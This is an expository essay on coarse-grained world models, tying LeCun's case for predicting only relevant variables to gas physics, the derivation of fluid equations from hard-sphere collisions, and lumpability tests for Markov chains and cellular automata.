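# Coarse-grained world models: predicting the variables that matter instead of the full state

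## The argument and the terms it needs

A coarse-grained world model predicts how a few chosen variables will change, rather than the full state of the world. Physicists have long described a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature instead of tracking its molecules. AI researchers have applied the same idea to machines that plan, such as robots and self-driving cars, because each camera frame contains millions of numbers and few of them are relevant to what the machine should do next.

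### A car at a fork

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a car approaching a fork in the road. Suppose a second driver follows it. The *fine-grained state* of the scene, which physicists call the microstate, is its complete description at the most detailed level anyone considers. Here, that means the position and velocity of every atom in the car, the tarmac and the trees. The second driver uses only the approximate position, direction and speed of the car in front. A *coarse-graining map* is the rule that takes the full description to those few values. It is many-to-one, because the leaves can hang in countless arrangements without changing the car's speed. The resulting values are the *coarse state*, which physicists call the macrostate. If x is the fine-grained state and φ is the map, the coarse state is z = φ(x).

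Choosing variables sorts fine-grained states into bins. Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, puts two fine-grained states in the same bin exactly when every retained variable has the same value on both. His smallest example has four fine-grained states, the pairs of binary digits 00, 01, 10 and 11. Retaining only the first digit gives two bins, or coarse states, {00, 01} and {10, 11}, while retaining both digits recovers the full description.

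A *Markov process* is a random process whose future depends on its past only through its present state:

P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, zₜ₋₁, …) = P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ)

The car's position alone is not enough to predict where it will be next. One photograph cannot show whether the car is parked or doing 80 km/h, so an earlier photograph still helps with the prediction. It helps much less once velocity is added to the coarse state. According to *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), grouping the states of a Markov process produces another Markov process only if the grouping meets a certain condition. A coarse description is *self-consistent*, or closed, when its next-step probabilities depend only on the present coarse state and the action taken, whatever the discarded details are.

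Position and velocity still do not determine which branch the car will take. A *stochastic model* returns a probability distribution over next states, here perhaps a 50% chance each of left and right, while a deterministic model returns a single next state.

In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) define a *world model* as a model that takes the state at time t and an imagined action as input and outputs the state at time t + 1. In the example, the action is the second driver's choice to brake or keep going, and the model has to predict, among other things, the turn of the car in front. This definition doesn't require a coarse state, so a simulator of every atom would also satisfy it. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) makes selecting what to predict part of the concept, on the grounds that a model built to answer questions about actions can keep the futures that matter to a decision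 and drop other observable variation.

Two quantities from information theory measure how much information a selection keeps. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity X measures in bits how unsure someone is of its value: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the value x. The *mutual information* of X and Y is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces the entropy of X: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains after learning Y. If left and right are equally likely, the car's turn has an entropy of 1 bit. If its indicator is right nine times in ten, a driver who sees it still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the indicator provides 0.53 bits of information about the turn. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) applies the same measures to an agent's memory, using the mutual information between the memory and the next observation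 to measure how much the memory helps the agent predict.

A coarse state cannot carry more information about the future than the fine-grained state it comes from. The case for coarse variables therefore has to rest on the resources an agent would need to handle the full state, and on how little of that state the agent needs.

### Four premises and a conclusion

1. *No agent can measure the full state.* Sensors are noisy and cover a small part of the world. No instrument reports the velocity of each molecule in a room.
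2. *Small errors in the measured state grow.* In a chaotic system the gap between the true state and the estimated one multiplies by a roughly constant factor in each interval of time, for as long as it stays small. If it doubles every second, a measurement a thousand times as precise extends the forecast by about ten seconds, and one a million times as precise by about twenty.
3. *Computing the full state costs too much.* Even from an exact start, someone would have to work out the motion of every part, and do it faster than the world gets there by itself.
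4. *An agent needs only some of the consequences.* The second driver has to know where the car in front will be. Where the leaves will be does not matter.

The conclusion is that the agent should find coarse variables that have their own predictive rule, and should treat everything else as random.

The premises explain why an agent would want such variables, but they don't establish that any exist. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026), a speculative preprint from ByteDance's research group Seed, supplies the missing premise that the physical world admits coarse-graining. Li argues that if every outcome depended sensitively on the exact position of every atom, nobody could predict any system smaller than the universe. His evidence is the success of thermodynamics, which lets us predict how a gas expands without following its particles. This is good evidence for gases,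 but it doesn't show that every system an agent will meet has a similarly small set of variables. The growth of small errors counts somewhat against that broader claim, since an error that starts among the atoms may end up in the variables the agent cares about. For example, a momentary distraction can decide which way the driver in front turns. The last clause of the conclusion allows the coarse rule to return odds so that it can cover such cases.

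### LeCun's statement of it

Yann LeCun is the argument's most prominent advocate within AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. He makes the argument at length in a conversation with James Manyika of Google in the journal *Dædalus*. LeCun argues that one could describe their conversation in terms of quantum field theory instead of psychology, but this would require measuring the wave function of a cube of space containing both men and then running an immense quantum computation. People instead invent abstractions that let them make predictions, from particles, atoms and molecules up to organisms and societies. In his view, the level of abstraction defines a branch of science.

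LeCun adds two cases from physics. Astronomers could predict the paths of the planets for centuries, but their rules were awkward because some planets at times seem to move backwards. In a model where the Earth also circles the Sun, the backward motion is what an observer on a faster orbit should see. The gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure to its temperature while leaving out almost everything about the molecules. LeCun says we call whatever we do not know about the system "entropy or heat". This is imprecise, since heat is energy in transfer, but entropy does measure how much the macrostate leaves open about the microstate.

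The two cases support different points. Putting the Sun at the centre keeps all the detail and describes the same positions in better coordinates. Li warns against mistaking a convenient coordinate system for a discovery about which differences matter, and calls this the "reparameterization fallacy". The gas law does discard detail, so it is the better example for the argument, but it relates variables at one moment, and showing why those variables suffice requires a separate derivation.

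LeCun then makes the broader claim that identifying the information that is useful for prediction and eliminating what nobody can predict is "at the root of science and, I would argue ...". The history of science supports the first part of this claim, but the part about intelligence is an extrapolation. The examples he gives for it in LeCun and Manyika are achievements of scientific communities over generations, which are weak evidence about how a single mind works.

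The formula also treats two reasons for dropping a detail, that it is unpredictable and that it is irrelevant, as if they were the same. It is easy to predict that the trees beside the road will still be there in five seconds, but the second driver has no use for that prediction. The driver does need to know which branch the car will take at the fork, even though that is hard to predict, and an agent that dropped everything unpredictable would drop this too. The 2022 position paper is more careful here than the later slogan, because LeCun gives the model two ways to handle uncertainty. The encoder, the network that turns observations into a coarse state, can ignore the trees and the texture of the pavement, while a separate variable inside the predictor represents whether the car goes left or right.

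That paper, which LeCun wrote while at Meta, already contains all four premises. He writes that the world is unpredictable because some of it is chaotic and some of it is not fully observable. He adds that nobody can predict the texture of a carpet, leaves in the wind or ripples on a pond over long periods without enormous resources, and that only a small part of the perceived state is relevant to a given task. He doesn't claim to be the first to have these ideas, and traces the world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943 and to control engineering in the 1950s. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview from four months earlier, already uses the examples of leaves and traffic. LeCun makes the comparison with physics explicit in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), where he describes a physicist's model as a state vector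 of relevant variables, with irrelevant and unpredictable information removed.

LeCun disagrees with one part of the conclusion as worded above. In the lecture slides *World Models*, LeCun (2026) advises researchers to abandon probabilistic models in favour of energy-based ones, which score how compatible a future is with the present and need not assign it a probability. He argues that nobody knows how to write down a distribution over all possible video frames. This is a strong objection to predicting pixels but a weak one to predicting coarse variables, since a distribution over two branches of a road takes only one number. LeCun's own 2025 slides propose planning for either the worst case or the average case. Planning for the worst case requires only a list of possible outcomes, but planning for the average case also requires a weight for each outcome.

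### What unlimited computing would change

Unlimited computing power would remove the difficulty of computing the full state, but not the problems of poor measurement and error growth. An agent could infer some hidden quantities from a long record of others, but noisy sensors would still keep it from knowing the exact state. Error growth would be harmless only if the agent measured the state perfectly and the world had no randomness of its own.

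Such an agent would still have to predict in probabilities, but it would not need coarse variables. It could assign a probability to every fine-grained state compatible with its measurements, use the laws of physics to compute how the whole distribution changes, and read off the probability that the car turns left. Imperfect measurement and growing errors are therefore enough to make probabilities necessary, while the need for coarse variables with their own rule comes from limited computational resources. The agent needs only some of the consequences in either case, but if computing the detail took no resources, it could ignore the rest without having to.

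No physical agent can hold a separate record for each state the world might be in, because its memory is part of the world, and a part of a finite world has fewer possible states than the whole. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) describes an agent that may choose any dynamics, but even this agent must store what it knows in a physical memory for its control to depend on the state of its surroundings.

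Li therefore treats finite memory, computing and bandwidth as physical limits rather than engineering ones. He cites Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, one watt allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second. A litre of air holds some 2.4 × 10²² molecules, so a one-watt agent would need about seventy seconds to overwrite a single bit for each of them. A computer that never erases anything can in principle avoid this limit. Li also concludes from Landauer's principle that a bounded agent must think in discrete symbols, but this doesn't follow, because the principle limits how much an agent can erase and does not determine the form of its thoughts.

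His other argument holds even with unlimited computing power. An agent that does not know the laws of its world must learn them from repeated experience, and raw observations hardly ever repeat. For T observations drawn from N equally likely ones, the chance of any repeat is about 1 − exp(−T²/2N). A black-and-white image of 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so an agent that saw thirty images a second for eighty years would have about a two in a billion chance of seeing an exact repeat. The formula overstates the difficulty, because real images are far from equally likely and a learner can generalise from similar ones, but deciding which images are similar means deciding which differences to ignore.

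### Which variables, by what test, found how

The number of ways to sort fine-grained states into bins grows quickly, from 15 for four states to 115,975 for ten. Palessandro points out that for a finite deterministic system, an exhaustive search could in principle determine which variables will ever matter to a given prediction, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation required. For an unbounded system whose dynamics can carry out any computation, he proves that no algorithm can determine this for every candidate variable, because the question is then equivalent to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

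Researchers also disagree about whether choosing the variables requires a goal. *Panel Discussion*, an attendee's notes from the World Modeling Workshop 2026, records Yoshua Bengio's objection that each problem has its own relevant abstract space, which a neural network's learned space may not match. But Bengio also said that nobody has to fix a task first, since science finds compact laws before anyone designs the experiments that use them. LeCun replied with a hierarchy of levels, each defined by how far ahead it predicts, and a module that sets the model up for the current situation.

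A coarse state must be informative as well as predictable. Mapping every scene to the same value makes the state perfectly predictable but useless, a failure that machine-learning researchers call *collapse*. Maximizing information alone would bring back unpredictable details such as the leaves. LeCun asks for both properties and describes the result as a trade-off between completeness and predictability. He concedes that the design of the networks implicitly sets this trade-off. He suggests extra training on variables that matter for a class of tasks, but this requires knowing those variables in advance.

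Physicists found variables such as pressure and temperature by hand. At the workshop, the astrophysicist Shirley Ho asked where a machine, which has only the data, would get the supervision to learn a hierarchy of abstractions. In LeCun's architecture, the configuring module selects the information relevant to the task, but in 2022 Meta AI listed how to build and train that module among the things still to be defined.

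## A gas in a box, worked through

A litre of air at 20 °C and atmospheric pressure contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. If we ignore the molecules' rotation, the litre's microstate consists of three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, or about 1.5 × 10²³ in all. Storing them at eight bytes each would fill about 60 billion 20-terabyte hard drives. An engineer describes the same litre with three numbers: its pressure, volume and temperature.

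### How collisions amplify an error

The drives would be out of date almost at once. Suppose the recorded path of a molecule is off to one side by a small distance δ. The molecule then hits its neighbour at a slightly different point from the predicted one, and bounces off at an angle that differs by about 2δ/d, where d is a molecule's diameter. Before its next collision it flies a distance λ, the mean free path, so by then the error has grown to about 2λδ/d. In air λ is roughly 70 nanometres and d roughly 0.4, so each collision multiplies the error by about 350:

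δₙ ≈ δ₀ (2λ/d)ⁿ ≈ δ₀ × 350ⁿ

Once the error exceeds d, the predicted molecule misses a neighbour that the real one hits, and the forecast for that molecule is worthless. An initial error of one ten-billionth of a molecule's diameter ruins the forecast in four collisions. A molecule in air collides about once every 0.15 nanoseconds, so measuring a million times as precisely extends the forecast by less than half a nanosecond.

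In 1914 the French mathematician Émile Borel used this amplification to argue that the motion of gas molecules can only be treated statistically. He imagined moving a tiny mass at an astronomical distance, which very slightly changes the gravitational pull on molecules here. In the version usually quoted, which seems to come from the physicist Léon Brillouin, one gram of matter moves one centimetre at the distance of a star. Only the difference in pull between neighbouring molecules matters, since a pull they all share moves the whole gas together. For a star four light years away, this difference shifts a molecule by around 10⁻¹⁰⁸ metres between collisions. By the formula above, the shift takes about forty collisions, or six nanoseconds from when the change in gravity arrives, to grow large enough to change which molecules collide.

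The British physicist Michael Berry chose an even smaller disturbance, a single electron at the edge of the observable universe. Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* gives his answer as 60 molecular collisions. Hammett's notes on chaos for the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory give the same figure and cite a textbook exercise. A book passage in Anecdote's *The billiard ball example* (2007) instead gives fifty-six impacts between billiard balls, and adds that predicting even the ninth requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table. These second-hand accounts disagree on the details, but the formula gives a little over fifty collisions for molecules, so the size of the estimate is about right. These calculations treat molecules as classical balls. Quantum mechanics makes the forecast worse, because a molecule has no exact position and velocity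 to begin with.

### Why the averages hold still

Hammett adds that no butterfly can make it snow in New York in July. Chaos might make it rain six times that month instead of seven. Similarly, errors in a gas's microstate grow very quickly, but almost every microstate they could lead to has nearly the same averages.

The number of molecules in the left half of the box shows how steady an average is. If each of N molecules is equally likely to be in either half, independently of the others, the expected number on the left is N/2 and the standard deviation is (√N)/2. The relative fluctuation is the ratio of the two, 1/√N. For the litre of air, this is about 6 parts in a trillion. For a cubic micrometre of air, which contains about 25 million molecules, it is about 0.02%. A cube 10 nanometres wide contains only about 25 molecules, so the fluctuation is 20% and "the density of the air" no longer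 means much at that scale.

This steadiness may not extend to which half of the box contains more atoms. *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?*, a question on LessWrong, asks whether shifting one atom by a tenth of a nanometre, in a metre-wide box holding one mole of argon, changes which half has more atoms 20 seconds later. One commenter, who had not done the calculation, thought that the slowest sound waves might preserve some information about the starting state, but that the many faster ones would probably make the answer unpredictable. If that is right, nobody can predict which half will have more atoms, although anyone can predict that the two counts will agree to about one part in a trillion. Even a variable that covers half the box would then be predictable only if its values were also coarse.

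The 1/√N rule also requires the molecules to move independently. In a gust of wind they share a velocity, which averaging over more molecules does not remove. This shared motion lasts because collisions pass momentum from one molecule to another without changing the total.

Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, set out which quantities have this property in a gas of hard spheres, idealised molecules that interact only by bouncing off one another. If a quantity depends on a molecule's velocity and every collision preserves its total, it must be a combination of a constant, the three components of velocity and the square of the speed. The five conserved quantities are therefore the number of molecules, the three components of their momentum and their energy. Collisions erase any other pattern in the velocities within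 a few collision times. A local surplus of energy or momentum can only move elsewhere, which takes longer over greater distances. In a litre box 10 centimetres wide, a sound wave crosses in about 0.3 milliseconds, while a temperature difference in still air takes about a minute to even out by conduction. That minute is hundreds of billions of times longer than the interval between collisions, so density, flow velocity and temperature are good candidates for coarse variables.

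### From a gas law to a law of change

PV = nRT relates such variables only at one moment, in a gas at equilibrium. An engineer can use it to work out that the litre contains 0.042 moles of air, or that doubling the absolute temperature of a sealed, rigid box doubles the pressure. It can't be used to work out how long the box takes to cool or a punctured tyre takes to go flat. *What Is a Macrostate?* (Shalizi and Moore, 2003), a paper on whether such variables are objective, gives the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium as an example of variables whose present values predict their own future as well as possible. This is true, but near equilibrium the prediction is mostly that the values will stay the same.

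In 1907, Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised a model that does describe change and is simple enough to solve by hand. N molecules sit in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule, chosen uniformly at random, switches chambers. The fine-grained state lists which chamber each molecule is in and has 2ᴺ possible values. The coarse state is k, the number of molecules in the left chamber, and has N + 1 possible values.

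The chosen molecule is on the left with probability k/N, so:

k → k − 1 with probability k/N

k → k + 1 with probability 1 − k/N

Every list with the same k gives the same odds for the next k, regardless of which molecules are on the left. This is the general condition for a self-consistent description, so the count is exactly a Markov process.

In one step k changes on average by 1 − 2k/N. Its expected distance from N/2 therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2/N each time:

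E[kₜ] = N/2 + (k₀ − N/2)(1 − 2/N)ᵗ

If all 100 molecules start on the left, the expected count there after 50 steps is 50 + 50 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 68. The actual count has a standard deviation of about 4. After a few hundred steps, it settles around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, which is √N/2 again.

Each move is as likely as its reverse, but the count drifts towards the middle because about 10²⁹ lists have 50 molecules on the left and only one has all 100 there. The molecules will eventually all gather on the left again, but on average this happens once in 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about once every forty trillion years at a billion steps a second.

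The Ehrenfests made their count self-consistent by building chance into the molecules' motion. Real molecules follow definite laws, so the probabilities in a coarse rule for them need some other justification. The mathematician Mark Kac invented a deterministic model in 1956 that shows the difficulty. In his model, 1,000 white balls sit around a ring, one at each of 1,000 points, and 100 of the points are marked. At every step each ball moves to the next point, and it switches between white and black if the point it left was marked.

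An observer who sees only the number of white balls might assume that a tenth of the balls of each colour are at marked points at every step. Then the excess of white over black shrinks by a fifth each step, and about 55% of the balls are white after ten steps. This works well early on for most arrangements of the marks. But after 1,000 steps each ball has left all 100 marked points once. Since 100 is an even number of colour changes, every ball is white again, while the observer's rule predicts an even mixture. The rule fails because the colours have become correlated with the positions of the marks, and the observer can't see this correlation from the number of white balls.

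### Levels of description

A gas can also be described at levels between the three numbers of thermodynamics and the full microstate. Shalizi and Moore arrange the descriptions in a hierarchy, in which adding up the values at a finer level gives those at a coarser one. They note that physicists can sometimes demonstrate this and otherwise believe it. The sizes in the table are for a litre of air, with cells a millimetre wide and, at Boltzmann's level, 50 intervals for each component of velocity.

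| Level | What it keeps | Numbers needed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | Totals or averages for the whole box | 3 | While the gas is uneven |
| Hydrodynamic | Density, flow velocity and temperature in each cell | 5 million | Where conditions change over a few mean free paths |
| Boltzmann's | How many molecules in each cell have each velocity | About 10¹¹ | Where molecules about to collide are correlated |
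| Microstate | Every position and velocity | 1.5 × 10²³ | |

The thermodynamic level fails when a gas expands suddenly. Suppose a membrane confines the gas to the left half of an insulated box, the right half is empty, and the membrane bursts. Just afterwards, the gas has the same available volume, number of molecules and energy as a gas that already fills the box evenly. Only the first gas is about to rush to the right, so these three quantities cannot predict what happens next. For an ideal gas, thermodynamics gives the final state, with the original temperature and half the original pressure, but no values for the time in between.

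The hydrodynamic level can describe most of the rush because it includes where the gas is and how fast it is moving. It fails at the thin leading edge, where molecules travel a long way between collisions and their velocities no longer follow the bell curve that the fluid equations assume. Boltzmann's level includes the whole distribution of velocities, so it can describe the edge too.

Even Boltzmann's level can fail in principle. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that the laws of mechanics work equally well backwards. If someone reversed every velocity after the gas had filled the box, the gas would return to the left half. Yet the reversed gas has almost the same number of molecules at each place and velocity as an ordinary gas that stays spread out. Only correlations between molecules distinguish the two. The error growth above helps to explain why nobody sees this reversal happen, since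 moving a gram of matter on another star would spoil it within nanoseconds.

### Deriving the fluid equations from collisions

Boltzmann's equation describes how f(x, v), the density of molecules at position x with velocity v, changes over time:

∂f/∂t + v·∇f = ∬ (f′f′₁ − f f₁) ((v − v₁)·ω)₊ dω dv₁

The left side describes molecules moving without colliding. On the right, the product f f₁ counts collisions that knock molecules out of velocity v, and f′f′₁ counts those that knock them into it. The last factor is the rate at which pairs meet, where ω is the direction of the line between their centres. Multiplying the two densities assumes that molecules about to collide are independent. Bodineau and colleagues point out that the description is not closed without this assumption, because the equation for one molecule's distribution contains the joint distribution of two, whose equation contains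 that of three, and so on.

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert included deriving the laws of fluids from the behavior of atoms in the sixth of his list of problems. His intended route went from Newton's laws to Boltzmann's equation, and from there to the fluid equations. *Hilbert's 6th Problem* (2013), a review, judged the first step to be still "too far from a complete rigorous theory". It separates the question of whether a hydrodynamic description exists from the questions of what its equations are and whether a gas comes to follow them.

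Oscar Lanford had proved the first step in 1975, but only for a fraction of the average time between a molecule's collisions, which in air is a fraction of 0.15 nanoseconds. Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, extended it to any period over which Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, then carried the proof over to a box and claimed to have completed Hilbert's programme. They assume the following:

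- The molecules are hard spheres in a two- or three-dimensional periodic box, so a sphere that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one.
- The gas is dilute. The number of spheres N goes to infinity and their diameter ε goes to zero while α = Nεᵈ⁻¹ stays fixed, where d is now the number of dimensions. The spheres then fill a vanishing share of the box.
- The start is random, with each sphere's position and velocity almost independent of the others'.
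- Boltzmann's equation, and later the fluid equation, has a smooth solution for the whole period.

Under these conditions, they prove that small groups of molecules stay almost independent. The joint distribution of a group differs from the product of its molecules' separate distributions by at most ε to some small positive power. They then let α, which measures how often molecules collide, go to infinity, and use earlier theorems about Boltzmann's equation to derive the compressible Euler equations, which describe flow without viscosity, and the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, which include viscosity and heat flow. The second derivation requires the gas to start close to equilibrium. Averages over the actual molecules converge in probability to the fluid solution, meaning that the chance of the gas starting in a state that leads them to differ noticeably from that solution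 goes to zero.

Recollisions are the hard part of the proof. When two spheres collide they become correlated, and if they meet again, directly or through a chain of others, the independence assumption fails. One recollision is very unlikely in a dilute gas, but the number of possible collision histories grows enormously over long times. Deng and colleagues draw each history as a diagram, which they call a "molecule", and cut it into small pieces whose probabilities they can bound. In a periodic box they also had to allow for a few spheres colliding any number of times, because the spheres don't eventually fly apart as they would in open space.

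All of this applies in a limit that a real litre of air is far from reaching. The 2025 theorem requires α, multiplied by the length of time and a bound on the solution (each counted as at least 1), to be much smaller than the square root of log|log ε|. For the litre, measured in box widths, α is about 400,000 and the square root is about 1.7. The proof therefore explains how a closed description can arise from collisions, but it doesn't give a usable bound on the error of that description in an actual box. The fluid equations are still right for air, as experiments have repeatedly confirmed.

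Mathematicians have received the work well, especially the 2024 paper. Deng won a Fields Medal in July 2026, which UChicago News' *UChicago Prof. Yu Deng receives Fields Medal, highest honor in mathematics* attributes to this work and his earlier research on waves. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (Deng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) lists the 2024 paper as due to appear in the *Annals of Mathematics* and its 2025 sequel only as a preprint. It extends the 2024 result to molecules that repel one another over a short distance, and notes that a preprint OpenAI released in October 2026 uses the same long-time strategy for some forces that also attract. Two groups have built on the strategy by different methods, which is some evidence that it is sound.

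Bodineau and colleagues, who have worked on the same problem for years, call the 2024 paper "a crucial advance". They are more reserved about the sequel, which they say "aims at addressing" two gaps between the earlier theorem and the fluid equations. They also note that its smoothness assumptions fail when shock waves form.

Quanta Magazine went further in *Epic Effort to Ground Physics in Math* (2025), writing that the three mathematicians "have illuminated why time can't flow in reverse". Deng and colleagues do present their theorem as a justification, near equilibrium, of how an irreversible law emerges from reversible mechanics. But Bodineau and colleagues credit Lanford with showing that the two are compatible, and the new proof extends his result to long times. Neither proof explains why a gas should start out with its molecules nearly independent, a condition that Loschmidt's reversed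 gas does not meet.

The result also does not cover liquids, or gases too dense to treat as nearly empty space. Bodineau and colleagues describe deriving the equations of real fluids directly from particles as "far from being understood". For these fluids, mathematicians have a full derivation only when they add randomness to the particles' motion, as the Ehrenfests did.

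## The test for a self-consistent coarse description

The Ehrenfests' count of molecules follows a rule of its own, while the rule an observer would guess for Kac's white balls eventually fails. One test separates the two cases. It predicts the coarse state one step ahead in two ways. Either run the full system for a step and then apply the coarse-graining map, or apply the map first and then use the coarse rule. If the two answers agree for every fine-grained state, the description is self-consistent. For a deterministic system with fine-grained rule F, map φ and coarse rule G, this means:

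φ(F(x)) = G(φ(x)) for every x

Mathematicians call this a commuting condition, because the order of the two operations makes no difference.

A suitable G exists exactly when any two fine-grained states in the same bin always move to the same bin, so we can apply the test without knowing G beforehand. For example, take Palessandro's four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and suppose we keep only the first digit. If each step flips both digits, a first digit of 0 always becomes 1 and a 1 always becomes 0, so the description passes. If each step instead swaps the two digits, the description fails. The states 00 and 01 both begin with 0, but 00 stays the same and 01 becomes 10, so no rule based on the first digit alone can predict both. Kac's ring fails for the same reason, since two arrangements with the same number of white balls can have different counts at the next step.

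A description that passes for one step passes for any number of steps, because each step ends in a state that the condition also covers:

φ(F(F(x))) = G(φ(F(x))) = G(G(φ(x)))

A rollout of the coarse rule therefore never drifts from the true coarse state. If an agent can act on the system, each action has its own F and G, and the condition must hold for every action.

### Grouping the states of a Markov chain

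When the fine-grained system moves at random, the two routes must give the same probabilities rather than the same state. The simplest case is a Markov chain, a Markov process that moves in separate steps through a list of states. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called a chain *lumpable* if grouping its states gives another Markov chain whose transition probabilities don't depend on where the original chain starts. *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes* (Tian and Kannan, 2006) quotes their condition that, for any two groups A and B, every state in A must have the same total probability of moving to B. These shared totals are the transition probabilities of the coarse rule.

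The chain below has four states in two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The last two columns add up the probabilities for each group.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To {1, 2} | To {3, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The chain can move directly to state 4 from state 1, with probability 0.1, but not from state 2. Even so, it stays in {1, 2} with probability 0.8 from either state. From states 3 and 4 it moves to {1, 2} with probability 0.3. The coarse rule therefore has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), and knowing the exact state would not improve a forecast of the next group.

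The same condition can be written with matrices. Let P contain the sixteen fine-grained probabilities and Q the four coarse ones. Let V record membership, with a row for each state, a column for each group, and a 1 where the state belongs to the group. The chain is lumpable if some Q satisfies:

PV = VQ

The left side applies the move and then the grouping, and the right side applies them in the opposite order, so this is the commuting condition again. Tian and Kannan use an equivalent form without Q, VUPV = PV, in which U averages over the states of each group. PV is the last two columns of the table, and the equation means that replacing each row of PV with its group's average leaves PV unchanged.

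### Closure error

If the second row is changed to (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2), the chain leaves {1, 2} with probability 0.5 from state 2, but still with probability 0.2 from state 1. If w is the probability that a chain in {1, 2} is in state 1, the probability that it leaves is 0.2w + 0.5(1 − w). This ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 depending on w, which the coarse state does not record.

The *closure error* is how far a coarse description falls short of being self-consistent. One way to measure it is by the worst case, the largest difference in next-step coarse probabilities between two fine-grained states in the same bin:

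ε = max ½ Σ |P(z′ | x, a) − P(z′ | x′, a)|

The sum is over the next coarse states z′, and the maximum is over actions a and pairs x, x′ in the same bin. The original chain has ε = 0 and the changed one has ε = 0.3.

This number, ε, limits how quickly a rollout's error can grow. If the coarse rule uses an average of the probabilities in each bin, the probability it gives any coarse outcome n steps ahead is off by at most nε. When ε is 0.001, a hundred-step forecast is off by at most 0.1. When ε is 0.3, the bound exceeds 1 after three steps and no longer guarantees anything.

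Another measure, I(zₜ₊₁; xₜ | zₜ), is the average number of bits of information that the discarded detail would add about the next coarse state. If the changed chain is in {1, 2} and equally likely to be in either, this is about 0.07 bits. The average depends on how often each fine-grained state occurs, so it can be small even when the worst case is bad.

An experimenter who places the changed chain in state 1 and then in state 2 will find that the probability of leaving {1, 2} is 0.2 from the first and 0.5 from the second. But when the chain runs undisturbed for a long time, its own motion keeps the mix of states nearly constant, so the probability of leaving {1, 2} stays between 0.37 and 0.39, whatever sequence of groups came before. Someone who had only watched the groups would therefore conclude that the coarse description was almost perfect.

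Kemeny and Snell's definition, also known as strong lumpability, excludes this kind of success because it must hold for every starting distribution. *On weak lumpability of a finite Markov chain* covers a weaker property, which requires the grouped chain to be Markov only for some starting distributions. Adding a variable may still repair a description that fails even this weaker test, as adding velocity improved the description of the car.

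### Testing 256 simple worlds

Hand-picked examples cannot show how often self-consistent descriptions exist. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), searched for them in a family of systems called the elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells, each black or white. All the cells update at once, and a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods and two outcomes for each, which makes 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 and sorted them into four classes by whether they settle down, produce repeating or nested patterns, look random, or produce localized structures that move and collide.

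Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and mapped each block to one coarse cell. They ran each automaton for N steps on every possible stretch of three neighbouring blocks, which is enough to determine what the middle block becomes. A map passed if any two stretches with the same coarse cells produced middle blocks that mapped to the same coarse cell, with no exceptions.

Rule 128 can be checked by hand. A cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now, so black regions shrink from both ends. If we group the cells into blocks of two and number the cells of three neighbouring blocks from 1 to 6, then after two steps cell 3 is black only if cells 1 to 5 were all black, and cell 4 only if cells 2 to 6 were. The middle block is therefore black-black only if all six cells were black.

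Suppose only black-black maps to black. The middle coarse cell is then black after the step exactly when all three coarse cells were black before it. This is rule 128 again, so the map passes the test and the coarse automaton follows the same rule as the fine one.

Now suppose that only white-white maps to white. Three black-black blocks become three black coarse cells. Two steps later the middle block is still black-black, so its coarse cell should stay black. Three black-white blocks also become three black coarse cells, but two steps later the middle block is white-white, so its coarse cell should turn white. No coarse rule can produce both results from the same three cells, so the map fails. Both maps single out one of the four block patterns, but under rule 128 a region's future depends on whether it is entirely black, and this map records only whether a block contains any black.

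The number of maps grows very quickly with block size. Excluding those that give every block the same colour, there are 14 two-colour maps for blocks of two cells, 65,534 for blocks of four, and over four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every two-colour map up to blocks of four. They also used a search that allows more colours. It starts by merging two block patterns into one coarse state and then merges whatever else the condition requires, until the map passes or only one state remains.

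Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, including some from all four classes. The sixteen exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. They suspected that they failed on these sixteen only because they lacked computing power.

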